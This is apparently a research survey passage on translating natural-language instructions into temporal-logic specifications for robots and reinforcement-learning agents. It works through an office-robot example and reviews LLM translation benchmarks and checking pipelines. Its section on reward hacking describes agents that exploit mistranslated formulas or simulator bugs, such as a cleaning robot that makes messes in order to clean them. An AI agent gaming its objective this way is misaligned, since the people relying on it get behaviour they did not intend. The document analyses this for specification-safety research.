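Suppose the learner multiplies future rewards by 0.95 for each step of delay, and the robot receives a reward of 1 on arrival. Under F lab ∧ F ¬wet, the short route is worth 0.95⁶ = 0.735 and the long one 0.95¹⁰ = 0.599. The optimal policy therefore takes the short route, which satisfies the formula with probability 1 but the intent with probability 0.

A policy that takes each route half the time also satisfies the formula with probability 1. If training moves the robot from this policy to the optimal one, the share of trips that meet the user's intent falls from one half to none. Nothing in the training statistics looks wrong, because the expected reward rises from 0.667 to 0.735 and the satisfaction rate stays at 100%.

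The short route isn't necessarily wet, but people tend to mention a hazard when it lies somewhere the robot might otherwise go. If the translator omits the prohibition, the easiest behaviour that still satisfies the formula may well be the prohibited one.

Adding a dry rug to the long route shows how other errors affect the robot's choice. The table is for a robot that picks at random when both routes earn the same.

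| Formula | Short route earns | Long route earns | Robot takes | Pr(formula) | Pr(intent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F lab ∧ G ¬wet (correct) | 0 | 0.599 | long | 1 | 1 |
| F lab ∧ F ¬wet | 0.735 | 0.599 | short | 1 | 0 |
| ¬wet U lab | 0 | 0.599 | long | 1 | 1 |
| F lab ∧ G ¬rug | 0.735 | 0 | short | 1 | 0 |
| F lab ∧ G ¬wet ∧ G ¬rug | 0 | 0 | either | 0 | 0.5 |

The formula ¬wet U lab does no harm here because the robot has no return trip to make. In the last row, the translator added a ban on the rug, which makes the formula too strong. The robot never satisfies it, but half of its trips are acceptable to the user, and these trips appear in the added term of the identity.

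The robot prefers the short route because of the discount. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) applies the discount only at steps where the automaton is in an accepting state, so the time needed to get there does not matter. With a reward of 1 for each step in *visited*, both routes are then worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 under the wrong formula, and the robot has no reason to prefer either. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) describes software that chooses with equal probability among all the actions most likely to satisfy the formula. In this building it would produce the indifferent policy, and the robot would get wet on about half its trips.

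### Planning, learning and apparent failures to learn

A planner has the MDP's probabilities from the start, so it can calculate the highest achievable Pr(formula) before the robot moves. For the last formula in the table, it would report a maximum of zero. The user would at least know that no policy in this building can satisfy the formula, even if the report does not mention a translation error. When someone corrects the formula, the planner only has to run again.

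A learner with the same formula tries both routes and earns nothing on either, so its reward curve is flat at zero. The curve would look the same if the agent had not explored enough or the reward were too rare to learn from. Voloshin and colleagues point out that sparse rewards are a common difficulty in this field. An engineer who sees the flat curve may therefore spend a long time adjusting the learning algorithm when the fault is in the formula.

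Longer training does not guarantee a near-optimal policy either. Littman and colleagues showed this for one "always" task. Yang and colleagues proved more generally that no learning algorithm can give this guarantee after finitely many interactions with an unknown environment, unless a fixed number of steps always decides whether the formula holds. "Dry now and at the next step" meets this condition, but F lab and G ¬wet do not.

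The proof uses pairs of environments like these two buildings. In the first, a robot faces two buttons. Each press of one button opens the lab with probability p, and each press of the other drops the robot into a pit with the same probability. Otherwise, nothing happens. In the second building, the buttons are swapped. The robot can tell which building it is in only by seeing one of these events, and the chance of seeing one in N presses is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a billion, a million presses give a chance of about 0.1%. For any N the designer chooses, a small enough p brings the chance as close to zero as one likes. So if the robot never gets into the lab, the designer cannot tell from the failed training alone whether the formula is impossible to satisfy or the robot has not learned how.

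A too-weak formula makes the measured success rate too high, because Pr(formula) is at least Pr(intent) under every policy, while a too-strong formula makes it too low. A team that investigates only low success rates will find the too-strong formulas, which are less dangerous, and deploy agents trained on the too-weak ones.

### Refining the formula to make learning easier

When training goes badly, an engineer may also suspect the specification. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2026) presents AutoSpec, a system that automates the search for a specification that is easier to learn from. It works with SpectRL, a small language where "achieve b" means reaching a region and "ensuring c" means staying within safe states on the way. If the agent's success rate on part of a task is below the user's threshold, AutoSpec changes that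 part and trains the agent again.

In one AutoSpec example, an agent crosses nine rooms through an intermediate region that contains a trap. The original specification counts the whole region as a good place to reach, so the agent sometimes ends up in the trap. AutoSpec uses the failed attempts to exclude the trap from the region, and the agent then learns a policy with a higher success rate.

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that all of AutoSpec's changes are refinements, meaning that every trajectory that satisfies the new specification also satisfies the old one. If the original specification allows only intended behaviour, so does the refinement. If an error made the original too strong, AutoSpec can never restore the acceptable behaviour that the error excluded, because a refinement cannot allow a trajectory that the original rules out.

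Refinement can make things worse when the original specification is too weak. The robot's correct task in SpectRL is to achieve *lab* while ensuring dry floor. Suppose the translator drops the "ensuring" clause, and the robot often gets stuck before it reaches the lab. AutoSpec first tries to shrink the safe region by removing places where the robot failed, but it identifies these from trajectories that entered unsafe states, and without the clause no state is unsafe. If shrinking the target region doesn't help either, AutoSpec adds a waypoint around the midpoints of successful trips. If those trips all used the 6-step route, their midpoint is step 3, in the puddle. The new task is to reach the puddle and then the lab. Every trip that achieves this also satisfies the mistranslated specification, so the refinement is sound by Ambadkar and colleagues' definition, even though it requires the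 robot to get wet, which the mistranslated specification only allowed.

### Translating before training or at run time

The learners described so far each train on a single formula. ARM-FM, for instance, has its foundation model write the reward machine before training begins. A different formula produces a different automaton, so even a small change to the task requires retraining, as Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*. They instead train one policy on many formulas so that it can follow a new one at run time without further training.

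The same mistranslation has different consequences before training and at run time. Before training, it shapes everything the agent learns, and correcting it requires a new training run. But training takes time, and somebody can watch the agent in simulation before it does any real work. At run time, the error affects a single task, and the user can rephrase the instruction immediately. But the robot may set off seconds after the translation, and there are no trial runs with that formula to inspect.

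Abate and colleagues' method also shows where the prohibition disappears. Each state of their automaton carries a formula for what remains to be done, and the policy receives this formula as input. After a dry first step, F lab ∧ G ¬wet stays the same because the ban still applies, but F lab ∧ F ¬wet becomes F lab because the robot has already been on dry floor. From then on, the policy has the same input as if the user had said "go to the lab". A policy that generalises well to new formulas will carry this one out well too.

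They also describe an earlier system, LTL2Action, which gives a reward only when the remaining formula has been reduced to "true". It can therefore reward the robot for satisfying two of the mistranslations, F lab ∧ F ¬wet and ¬wet U lab. It can't reward the robot for satisfying the correct formula, F lab ∧ G ¬wet, which never reduces to "true" because a permanent ban is never finished.

### When the formula is right and the reward is wrong

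An agent can also misbehave when the formula is correct but the reward doesn't encode it faithfully. This problem doesn't appear in the two-route building because nothing there is random. Suppose the formula is F lab ∧ G ¬wet, and the short corridor is dry on 90% of trips, but the robot can't check whether it is dry before entering. The short route now earns 0.9 × 0.735 = 0.662 on average, while the long one still earns 0.599. The robot takes the short route and violates the formula on one trip in ten, although the long route would satisfy it every time. It would choose the short route whenever the chance of a dry corridor was above 0.95⁴, or about 81%.

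A different discount factor would move the threshold but not remove the problem. Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward is optimality-preserving for all transition probabilities, even for a task as simple as "eventually reach b". Given any discounted reward, one can make a route that is certain to reach b so slow that a quick but risky route earns more. The proof also covers rewards that depend on the agent's entire history.

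Hahn and colleagues found a different flaw in an earlier method by Sadigh and colleagues (2014), which used Rabin automata. A Rabin automaton has one or more pairs of sets of transitions, with a "bad" set and a "good" set in each pair. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run takes bad transitions only finitely often and good ones infinitely often. Sadigh and colleagues gave each pair its own reward function, which penalised bad transitions and rewarded good ones. They claimed that if some policy satisfies the formula with certainty, then for one of the pairs, with a large enough penalty and a suitable discount factor, the policy that maximises the reward also satisfies the formula with certainty.

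Hahn and colleagues' counterexample is a two-by-two grid. The agent starts in one corner, the two neighbouring cells are good, and the opposite corner is forbidden. The action "rest" keeps the agent where it is, and "go" moves it to the other cell in its row with probability p and to the other cell in its column otherwise. The formula requires the agent to settle in either good cell and never enter the forbidden one. The agent can easily do this by choosing "go" once and then "rest" from then on.

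But each pair's reward is given in only one of the good cells. If the agent lands in the other, it has to move on to earn anything, and it may step into the forbidden corner. Suppose the rewarded cell is in the starting row, and let x be the agent's chance of settling there. It gets there directly with probability p. Otherwise it lands in the unrewarded good cell, from which it returns to the start with probability 1 − p. So x = p + (1 − p)²x, which gives x = 1/(2 − p). If the other good cell is rewarded instead, the chance of settling there is 1/(1 + p). At p = 0.5 both chances are 2/3, so the agent fails one time in three at a task that a policy of two instructions solves with certainty.

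Rewarding every visit to an accepting state also causes trouble with a single accepting condition. In an example by Voloshin and colleagues, action A leads to an accepting state that the agent revisits every second step. Action B leads with probability α to an accepting state that the agent revisits at every step, and otherwise to a dead end. The formula only requires infinitely many visits, so A is certain to satisfy it. With discount factor γ, the expected return is 1/(1 − γ²) for A and α/(1 − γ) for B, so B's is higher when α exceeds 1/(1 + γ). (Voloshin and colleagues give the threshold as 1/2 for any discount factor, but their own expression yields this only as γ approaches 1.) At γ = 0.95 and α = 0.9, the returns are 10.3 for A and 18 for B, so the agent chooses B, which has only a 90% chance of satisfying the formula.

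Hahn and colleagues' solution uses a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which has a single accepting condition and only a restricted form of choice between next states. They add a final state to the product. Each accepting transition leads to it with a small probability 1 − ζ, and the agent earns reward only for reaching it. A run that keeps taking accepting transitions will eventually reach the final state, however long the gaps between them. In the example of the corridor that is dry on 90% of trips, this reward makes the short route worth 0.9 and the long one 1, so the robot takes the long route and stays dry.

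For every ζ above some threshold below 1, the best policy for this reward is provably also best for the formula. The threshold depends on the environment, which the learner does not know. In one test problem, one choice leads through many accepting transitions but eventually fails the formula, while the other has none at first but eventually satisfies it. When ζ was too low, the learner rated the two equally and satisfied the formula half the time. With a higher ζ, it found the policy that always succeeds. Eventual discounting also has a bound: its policy's probability of satisfying the formula falls short of the best possible by at most 2 log(1/γ) times the largest average number of accepting visits in runs that fail. If that number is 1, the shortfall at γ = 0.95 is at most about 0.10.

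*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* removes the need for the unknown threshold by proving that a reward machine can encode any LTL formula in an optimality-preserving way if the agent maximises its long-run average reward instead of a discounted sum. A learner can then approach the optimal policy in the limit, though Yang and colleagues' result still rules out a guarantee after any finite number of steps. Unfaithful encodings are still available in practice. *Mungojerrie* (2021), which describes the software that grew out of Hahn and colleagues' work, states that one of its built-in reward schemes may produce sub-optimal strategies.

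An unfaithful reward leads to a Pr(formula) below what is achievable, which a tool with access to the MDP can detect without information about what the user meant. Hahn and colleagues checked their learned policies this way. The check can miss a mistranslation, because Pr(formula) can be at its maximum even when the formula is wrong. Replacing a faulty reward with a faithful one therefore does not correct the behaviour of a robot that is trying to satisfy the mistranslated formula F lab ∧ F ¬wet.

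### Do logical rewards prevent reward hacking?

Reward hacking occurs when an agent finds an effective but unintended way to earn reward. Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, describe it as a problem of translating complex specifications accurately into reward functions, and propose temporal logic as a remedy. In their example, taken from earlier work, an office-cleaning robot earns a reward for each mess it cleans up and learns to make messes so that it can clean them up. In their approach, the designer writes the requirement as a temporal-logic formula, and the system generates the reward from it.

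Li and colleagues use the robustness degree as a reward. It measures by how much a run satisfies or violates a formula. For "the robot is at least some distance from the obstacle", it is the margin by which that holds. "Always" takes the smallest margin over the run, "eventually" takes the largest, and "and" takes the smaller of its two parts. They compared this reward with hand-written ones on a simulated arm that had to reach a goal and avoid two obstacles. One hand-written reward added up the distances from the obstacles and subtracted the distance to the goal, so the arm could make up for being far from the goal by moving away from an obstacle that was no threat. The robustness reward does not allow this because it counts only the part with the smallest margin.

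In their experiments, the temporal-logic rewards led to faster learning and better policies. But they measured quality by the robustness degree, which only one group of policies had been trained on. The comparison shows that training on the formula helps the agent satisfy it. It did not test whether the formula expressed what the designers wanted, though there was little reason to doubt that it did, since they wrote it themselves for simple tasks.

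Training on a robustness reward does not guarantee that the agent will satisfy even the formula as written, because the learner maximises average robustness rather than the probability of satisfaction. Suppose one route always passes the puddle at a distance of 10 centimetres. Another usually keeps a metre away, but one time in five the robot ends up a metre inside the puddle. The average margins are 0.1 metres and 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 metres, so the robot picks the second route, even though only the first always avoids the puddle. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) avoids this problem for a related logic for real-valued signals. It converts formulas into reward machines whose reward-maximising policies satisfy the specification with probability 1. In its experiments, agents trained with these reward machines satisfied their specifications more often than agents trained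 directly on robustness.

If the reward encodes the formula faithfully, the agent can't earn a high reward by violating the formula, which rules out the errors that come from choosing reward values by hand. But it can still earn a high reward by satisfying a formula that doesn't match the intent. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that reward hacking often means optimising the objective exactly as specified, which is what an agent does when it optimises a mistranslated formula.

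Under the robustness reward, the office robot's score for G ¬wet is its smallest distance from the puddle during the trip, while its score for F ¬wet is the largest distance. If the robot starts five metres from the puddle, its score for F ¬wet is at least five metres, even if it then walks through the water.

The cleaning robot can also end up making messes just to clear them up. Suppose the user says "keep clearing up messes" and the translator writes G F *clear*, which means "at every point, the robot will clear up a mess at some later step". If nobody else in the office drops anything, the robot can satisfy this formula only by making messes for ever. F G *clean*, which means "from some point on, the office stays clean", gives the robot no reason to make a mess, although it doesn't forbid making one before that point.

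*AI Finds A Way* distinguishes such flaws in the reward from cases where the agent exploits bugs or gaps in its environment. Those exploits can occur even when the formula is correct and the reward is faithful to it. If the simulator registers *wet* only when the robot's centre is over the puddle, a robot that drives along the edge with two wheels in the water satisfies G ¬wet in the simulator and is rewarded for it.

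## How often a valid formula has the wrong meaning

Planetarium, a 2024 benchmark by Zuo and colleagues, provided an early measurement of how often a model's output is accepted by the tools but doesn't mean what was said. The model is given a PDDL domain file and an English description of a planning task, and has to write the matching problem file. The tasks involve stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. Of GPT-4o's problem files, 96.1% parsed and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% were correct, so about 70% were solvable but wrong.

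By these figures, 74% of the solvable files were wrong, which is the rate that matters to someone about to run the plan. Testing for solvability would have caught very few of the errors, because 93% of the wrong files were solvable.

Some of this gap comes from differences that leave the goal unchanged. The benchmark's block and ball domains have no object types, but the models often declared types anyway, as other published versions of these domains do. A file with extra types fails the comparison even if its goal is right, and accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored the types. The models also had to write out the initial state, and mistakes there count as errors too, although a working robot would usually get that state from its map and sensors.

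GPT-4o is more than two years old, so its scores are mainly of historical interest. The study's best result, 34.2%, came from Gemma 2 27B, an open model that Zuo and colleagues had trained on examples from the benchmark.

### Requirements from real systems

Ma and colleagues measured both the validity and the meaning of formulas generated from 112 aerospace requirements, which come from a spacecraft's sun-search controller and a propulsion management system. Two annotators independently wrote a reference formula for each requirement, and a senior engineer reviewed the final versions. They used Spot to check whether each generated formula was valid, and two experts judged whether it was equivalent to the reference.

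In the paper that introduced Req2LTL, GPT-4o got 49 of the 112 formulas right when simply asked for them. With Req2LTL, the model first breaks the requirement into a tree of conditions, time operators and basic facts. A program then checks that the tree has no missing or surplus parts, and fixed rules convert it into LTL. GPT-4o got 99 formulas right this way, or 88.4%.

The counts below are calculated from the published percentages, assuming that every correct formula was also valid. NL2TL, an earlier translator, relied on a specially trained model. Ma and colleagues adapted it into a prompting method for GPT-4o to use as a comparison.

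| Method, with GPT-4o | Valid | Correct | Valid but wrong | Wrong share of valid formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 100 | 49 | 51 | 51% |
| NL2TL | 106 | 73 | 33 | 31% |
| Req2LTL without the tree check | 101 | 95 | 6 | 6% |
| Req2LTL in full | 112 | 99 | 13 | 12% |

The last two rows show that the tree check made 11 more formulas valid but only four more correct, so the number of valid but wrong formulas rose from six to 13. Quansah and Bonnah's repairs had the same side effect. These are small numbers from separate runs, and the full method still produces the most correct formulas. But an engineer who uses it gets no rejected formulas, and about one in eight or nine of the accepted ones is wrong.

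Ma and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to ambiguity or missing context in the requirements, as with "as soon as possible". The direct requests failed because GPT-4o often misread the timing or flattened nested conditions, though it found 98.5% of the basic facts in the requirements.

Accuracy depends heavily on the type of sentence. On three public benchmarks of short instructions, NL2TL matched the reference formula exactly about 96% of the time, compared with 65% on the aerospace requirements. The aerospace sentences are almost three times as long on average, and 63% of them have at least two layers of nesting, compared with 10% of the benchmark sentences. Some of the public examples may also have been in the models' training data. This is unlikely for the aerospace requirements because they are confidential, but that also prevents outsiders from checking the reference formulas.

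Newer models do better on requirements of this kind. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (August 2026), Alexandra Newcomb and Omar Ochoa tested six models on 15 requirements from public software documents. Each model translated each requirement five times in separate sessions. Newcomb and Ochoa checked the resulting 450 formulas by hand and found about 115 wrong. GPT 5.2 was right most often, at 83%, and GPT 5-mini least often, at 63%.

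They also recorded what was wrong with each failed formula, and some had more than one fault:

| Fault | Cases |
|---|---|
| Part of the requirement missing | 32 |
| Proposition badly formulated | 29 |
| May be true although the system violates the requirement | 23 |
| Expected temporal operator missing | 18 |
| Proposition defined but not used | 12 |
| Proposition written in the negative | 8 |
| Implication that the requirement did not contain | 7 |
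| Operator used incorrectly | 6 |
| Wrong syntax | 2 |

A strict parser would probably reject more than the two syntax errors counted, because Newcomb and Ochoa generally overlooked minor slips in notation, such as ∧ where the prompt had asked for &. However, some of the faults may not affect the meaning, since a formula with a negatively worded or unused proposition can still accept exactly the right traces.

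Two of the 15 requirements account for 47 of the wrong formulas. One of them permits manual override of an automatic mode except during two conditions called EMCON and HERO. GPT 5-mini translated it as

G ((auto ∧ ¬emcon ∧ ¬hero) → X override)

where *auto* means that the automatic mode is selected and *override* that manual override is permitted. In normal conditions, this formula requires the system to permit override at the next step. During EMCON or HERO, the left side of the arrow is false, which makes the implication true whatever the system does. The formula therefore fails to forbid override in the only situations where the requirement forbids it. The office robot's translator makes a similar mistake when it loses the ban on wet floors.

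Four of the six models got this requirement wrong in all five attempts, so asking again would rarely have helped. The other difficult requirement lets only the person who started a call talk, while everyone else can only listen. Many of the formulas covered just one of the two groups. But all 30 translations of a requirement that Newcomb and Ochoa had rated "hard" were correct, probably because its text states what triggers an action and when the action should stop.

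Without the two worst requirements, the error rate would fall from about 25% to 17%. Because the requirements were few and chosen for variety, neither figure is a good estimate of the error rate for software documents in general.

### Too weak or too strong

These studies count a formula that forbids too much and one that forbids too little as the same kind of error. Danso, Hasan and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard*. They tested seven older models, from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 306 sentences derived from Greenman and colleagues' surveys and 141 from textbooks. The models received the propositions in advance so that NuSMV, a model checker, could test whether the generated formula implied the reference and vice versa.

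Averaged over all models and prompts, about half the outputs were well-formed, and the rate of equivalence to the reference was 24.37%. It is unclear whether that rate is a share of all outputs or only of the well-formed ones. If it is a share of all outputs, about half of the well-formed formulas were correct. But Danso and colleagues state that they excluded malformed formulas from their accuracy calculations, in which case about a quarter of the well-formed formulas were correct.

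The reference implied the generated formula in 34.45% of cases, and the generated formula implied the reference in 31.51%. Subtracting the equivalent formulas, which both figures include, leaves about 10% that were too weak and 7% that were too strong. Danso and colleagues see a tendency towards over-specification, but by their own definitions formulas were slightly more often too weak than too strong.

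The 31.51% is also the share of translations that were safe in the sense of the previous section, because any guarantee about the formula would also hold for the reference. Most of these were safe because they were correct. Relatively few wrong formulas were stricter than the reference, and some of those may have been contradictions, which imply everything.

Danso and colleagues got better results by having the models build each formula from Python objects, with one class for each operator. This made it hard to produce a malformed formula, and the strongest models reached more than 61% equivalence. Over a third of their formulas were still wrong, mostly because a temporal operator covered too much or too little of the formula.

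They also tested a newer model, Claude 4.5, on 56 security requirements, such as when a user must log in again. Between 37.5% and 59.4% of the translations were equivalent to the reference, depending on the prompt. On 56 sentences from the survey set, the range was 46% to 54%. Both samples are small, and the security percentages appear to be out of 32 formulas rather than 56, presumably because the model checker could not compare the rest. Greenman and colleagues found that people also have difficulty with the survey sentences.

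### Randomly generated formulas

The June 2026 benchmark by Bayat and colleagues is the largest of the LTL tests and includes the most recent models in these studies. They started from formulas instead of sentences, using Spot to generate random formulas and then removing duplicates, contradictions and tautologies. That left 897 formulas, and adding equivalent rewritings of many of them brought the total to 1,475. Fixed rules turned each formula into rather stilted English, and three language models each paraphrased the result, giving four sentences per formula, or 5,900 in all. The models under test then translated the sentences back into LTL.

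The table gives the share of translations that were equivalent to the reference when the prompt contained instructions but no examples. The last column covers sentences from VLTL, the benchmark by English and colleagues.

| Model | Generated formulas | VLTL |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.69% | 69.05% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.78% | 73.81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.03% | 71.43% |
| Mistral Medium | 51.31% | 61.90% |
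| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.54% | 66.67% |

Adding examples to the prompt raised accuracy on the generated formulas to 68.98% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 66.75% for GPT-5.5. Bayat and colleagues do not report how many of the wrong outputs were valid formulas. They removed contradictions and tautologies from the reference formulas but not from the models' answers. Claude Opus 4.7's 31% error rate is therefore an upper limit on its rate of silent errors in this test.

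Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex. Bayat and colleagues estimated the separate effects of several measures of complexity. The size of the smallest Büchi automaton they could find for the formula had the strongest effect. A one-standard-deviation increase in that size cut the odds of a correct translation by more than half, with the other measures held constant. Sentence length had little effect and was statistically significant for only one of the five models.

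One reason to expect fewer errors with everyday instructions is that they are simpler than many of the benchmark's formulas. The largest formulas in the benchmark have 80 operators and propositions in total, with temporal operators nested up to nine deep. The robot's formula, F lab ∧ G ¬wet, has six operators and propositions and no nested temporal operators. People seldom give instructions as complicated as the larger random formulas, and if they did, they would probably break them into several sentences.

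The reference formulas also don't always match what an English speaker would mean. One example in the prompt is "If prop_1 holds, then from that point on prop_2 must always hold", with the reference formula prop_1 → G prop_2. This formula applies only if prop_1 holds at the first step. Most people would probably read the sentence as a standing rule, G (prop_1 → G prop_2). A model that gave the second formula would count as wrong on the benchmark, although a user might well prefer it.

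Some of the paraphrases were faulty too. Bayat and colleagues checked those that none of the five models had translated correctly and rewrote the faulty ones. This changed 29.3% of the paraphrases and raised the average score by 9 to 11 percentage points. They did not check paraphrases that at least one model had translated correctly, so a few faulty ones may remain.

In another respect, the benchmark is easier than real use, because it supplies placeholders such as prop_1 that the model does not have to connect to anything. When Bayat and colleagues replaced the placeholders with coloured regions and rewrote the sentences as instructions to a vehicle, Claude Opus 4.7 got only 48.37% right. They attribute the drop to grounding and the need to interpret the actions, though the instructions still had the unusual logic of the random formulas.

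The VLTL scores are harder to explain. Bayat and colleagues cite accuracies of around 95% to 100% from the VLTL paper, but their own best models reached only 69% to 76% on VLTL sentences, depending on the model and whether the prompt included examples. They do not discuss the difference. Their scores are consistent with a test of 42 sentences (29 out of 42 is 69.05%), and they count 42 distinct formulas in VLTL. The full VLTL set reuses its formulas many times with different propositions and wording. If the easy formulas recur most often, accuracy would be higher on the full set than on a test with one sentence per formula, which weights all formulas equally. Differences in prompts or wording could also contribute. In a test of that size, each sentence is worth 2.4 percentage points, so GPT-5.5's lead over Claude Opus 4.7 in the last column is two sentences.

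### From wrong formulas to wrong behaviour

None of these studies measured how often a wrong formula makes an agent do something the user did not want. Zuo and colleagues ran planners on the wrong problem files, but only to check whether a plan existed. Bayat and colleagues have software that can build a controller from a formula, but they used it only on correct translations. They did not study how translation errors affect controllers or the effect of asking users to confirm the formula, and they leave both to future work.

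The two rates could differ greatly. An equivalence test for LTL compares formulas over all possible traces, including traces that no robot in a given building could produce. The formula ¬wet U lab always fails such a test against F lab ∧ G ¬wet, but it leads to the right behaviour in the two-route building from the previous section. Zuo and colleagues' comparison is a little closer to practice because it accounts for which goal states the agent can reach.

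The share of harmful errors could also be high, since an agent will probably take a forbidden shortcut if the translator has dropped the ban. Many systems have to satisfy more than one formula. If each translation has an 88.4% chance of being correct, which is Req2LTL's rate, and the errors are independent, the chance that ten translations are all correct is 29%.

Existing benchmarks could help measure this, because they already contain reference formulas. Researchers could build a controller from each wrong translation and test whether its behaviour in a simulated environment satisfies the reference. They would need to do this in several environments, because the same error can be harmless in one and not in another.

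## Reported cases in planners, robots and learning agents

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) come close to supplying that measurement in *TESS*, with a planner for household robots that they tested in VirtualHome, a text-based simulator of apartments. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, turns each request into a list of facts that must be true at the end, such as (CLEAN, plate-245) or (on, plate-245, coffeetable-215). The robot explores the apartment until it finds the objects on the list, then searches for a series of actions that makes every fact true.

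The model translated 960 of 1,000 requests correctly. With its translations, the robot completed 80.0% of the tasks, compared with 82.0% when Xu and colleagues supplied the correct goal for every task. The 40 wrong translations therefore caused a net loss of about 20 tasks. In a version built on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, 10.9% of the translations (about 109) were wrong, and supplying correct goals raised the success rate from 80.2% to 84.8%, a difference of about 46 tasks.

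By these figures, between two-fifths and half of the wrong translations turned a success into a failure. The share would be higher among tasks that the robot could have completed with a correct goal, since some of the mistranslated tasks would have failed anyway. But the success rates do not distinguish between a robot that did something the user did not want and one that never finished. TESS goals also describe only the final state, so they cannot require a robot to keep off the wet floor on its way to the lab.

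Translation still worked better than asking the model after every action whether the task was complete, which Xu and colleagues also tried. The model translated 94 of 100 requests correctly, but when it was questioned after every action, it answered correctly throughout on 67 of the 100 tasks. The repeated questions also used almost 200 times as much input text. Systems that had a language model write the plan directly misread requests too. In one example, the user wanted two clean pans inside the stove, and the plan put them on top.

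### Goals with an extra or wrong condition

Xu and colleagues inspected the 40 wrong translations by hand and found three types of error. They give an example of each but no counts.

| Request | Error in the goal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Please go to dishwasher-103 and close it so nothing is left open" | Also requires the robot to be near the dishwasher at the end | The robot completes the task |
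| "Grab A1 as well as A2 and make sure they are both inside B" | Also requires the robot to be holding A1 and A2 at the end | No plan satisfies the goal |
| "Move bag-514 so it sits on shoe_rack-512" | Uses *sitting_on*, which applies only to the robot, instead of *on* | No plan, or a plan that does not do the task |

The dishwasher goal is too strong but harmless, because the robot has to be near the dishwasher to close it. It is arguably not an error, since the user did say "go to". Xu and colleagues generated the reference goals from templates and then had a GPT model write a natural request for each, so a request can contain something that its reference goal lacks.

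The request to grab A1 and A2 produces a contradictory goal, because an object cannot be in the robot's hand and inside B at once. Most planners would report that no plan exists, but TESS keeps the first partial plan that satisfies the most facts, and the robot carries it out. No state satisfies more than two of the goal's four facts, and picking up both objects is the quickest way to satisfy two. The robot would therefore probably pick them up and stop, without an error message. Xu and colleagues list TESS's inability to recognise unsolvable problems as one of its limitations.

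The bag example involves a figure of speech. In the translator's prompt, *sitting_on* can only relate the robot to an object, but the wrong goal still passed the system's validity checks, which include a test that every predicate is on the permitted list. Such an error is silent when the resulting plan satisfies the translated goal but misses the real one, which Xu and colleagues note can happen.

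### Requests that the formal language cannot express

Sometimes no correct translation exists, and the translator has to say so. Balyo and colleagues tested this with the 45 inexpressible goals in their set of 90 game-testing goals. Employees of their company, Filuta AI, wrote the goals, and more than half came from people who had never written PDDL and had not seen the domain files. Each of the six models, all from mid-2025, wrote a PDDL goal for some of the inexpressible ones instead of refusing. Gemini 2.5 Flash did this least often, for two goals, and GPT-4.1 most often, for four. In total, the models did this in 18 of their 270 answers to inexpressible goals.

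An earlier prompt had produced many more. Balyo and colleagues reduced the number by listing reasons a goal might be impossible to express, such as a missing predicate or an ambiguous request.

The models also made the opposite mistake nine times, refusing a goal that PDDL could express. A wrong refusal is inconvenient, but the tester sees it along with a short explanation, whereas a false positive looks like any other answer. The published accuracy rates imply 33 wrong answers across the six models: the 18 false positives, the nine wrong refusals, one answer with invalid syntax, and five that were presumably valid goals with the wrong meaning. About 23 of these, the false positives and the five goals with the wrong meaning, would have passed a parser.

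Balyo and colleagues do not report running a planner on these goals, so the false positives are near misses. In their application, a planner works out how to bring the game into the state the tester wants to check. If the goal is wrong, the test could pass without checking what the tester asked about.

### A farm robot with two translators

Zuzuárregui and Carpin write in *As You Wish* that, in their tests, an earlier version of an agricultural planner at the University of California, Merced occasionally produced and executed missions that did not match what the user meant. They do not describe any of these missions or report how many there were. In that version, a language model wrote the mission as an XML file, and the software checked the file against a schema of the robot's available actions. A mission to measure the wrong tree would pass this check.

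Their new planner adds a second translator. One instance of Claude Sonnet 4 writes the mission, and another, which does not see the mission, writes an LTL formula from the same instruction. For example, a user might send the robot to the northernmost tree to take a temperature reading, then ask for a CO2 reading if the result is below 30°C and a thermal picture otherwise. The second translator's formula for this is

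moveToNorthMostTree ∧ X (takeTempReading ∧ X ((temp < 30 ∧ X takeCO2Reading) ∨ (temp ≥ 30 ∧ X takeThermalPic)))

Spot then generates some traces that satisfy the formula, and an arbiter judges whether they fit the instruction. The arbiter can be a person, but in the experiments it was GPT-5, which Zuzuárregui and Carpin chose because it comes from a different company than the translators. If the arbiter approves, the model checker SPIN tests whether every possible run of the mission satisfies the formula, and the robot starts only if the mission passes.

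In one mission, the user asked the robot to "take 2 CO2 readings of two trees next to each other". This could mean two readings between the trees, two readings of each tree, or one reading of each. The arbiter rejected the traces from the first formula, and the translator then produced a formula that the arbiter accepted. The system caught a misreading before the robot moved. However, the arbiter had only the same ambiguous sentence and background information as the translators, so its verdict was also a guess about what the user meant.

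The arbiter's mistakes can also lead the system to reject correct missions. If SPIN finds that a mission violates the formula, the system treats the mission as wrong, because the arbiter has already approved the formula. Suppose the office robot's mission correctly avoids the puddle, but the second translator drops a negation and writes F lab ∧ F wet. If the arbiter misses the error, SPIN will reject the mission, and the system will request new ones until one goes through the puddle or the attempts run out. Zuzuárregui and Carpin acknowledge that the arbiter can be wrong, but their procedure doesn't allow for this when SPIN rejects a mission.

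The planner also accepts only co-safe LTL, a fragment that leaves out "always" so that a finite run is enough to confirm any formula. This fragment cannot express the office robot's F lab ∧ G ¬wet. A translator could write ¬wet U lab instead, but the robot could then come home through the puddle. Once a run has satisfied a co-safe formula, nothing the robot does afterwards can violate it. A robot that took the right readings at the northernmost tree and then drove over the seedlings would still satisfy the formula above. The planner does require both translators to agree on the number of tasks in the mission, which would catch some unwanted additions.

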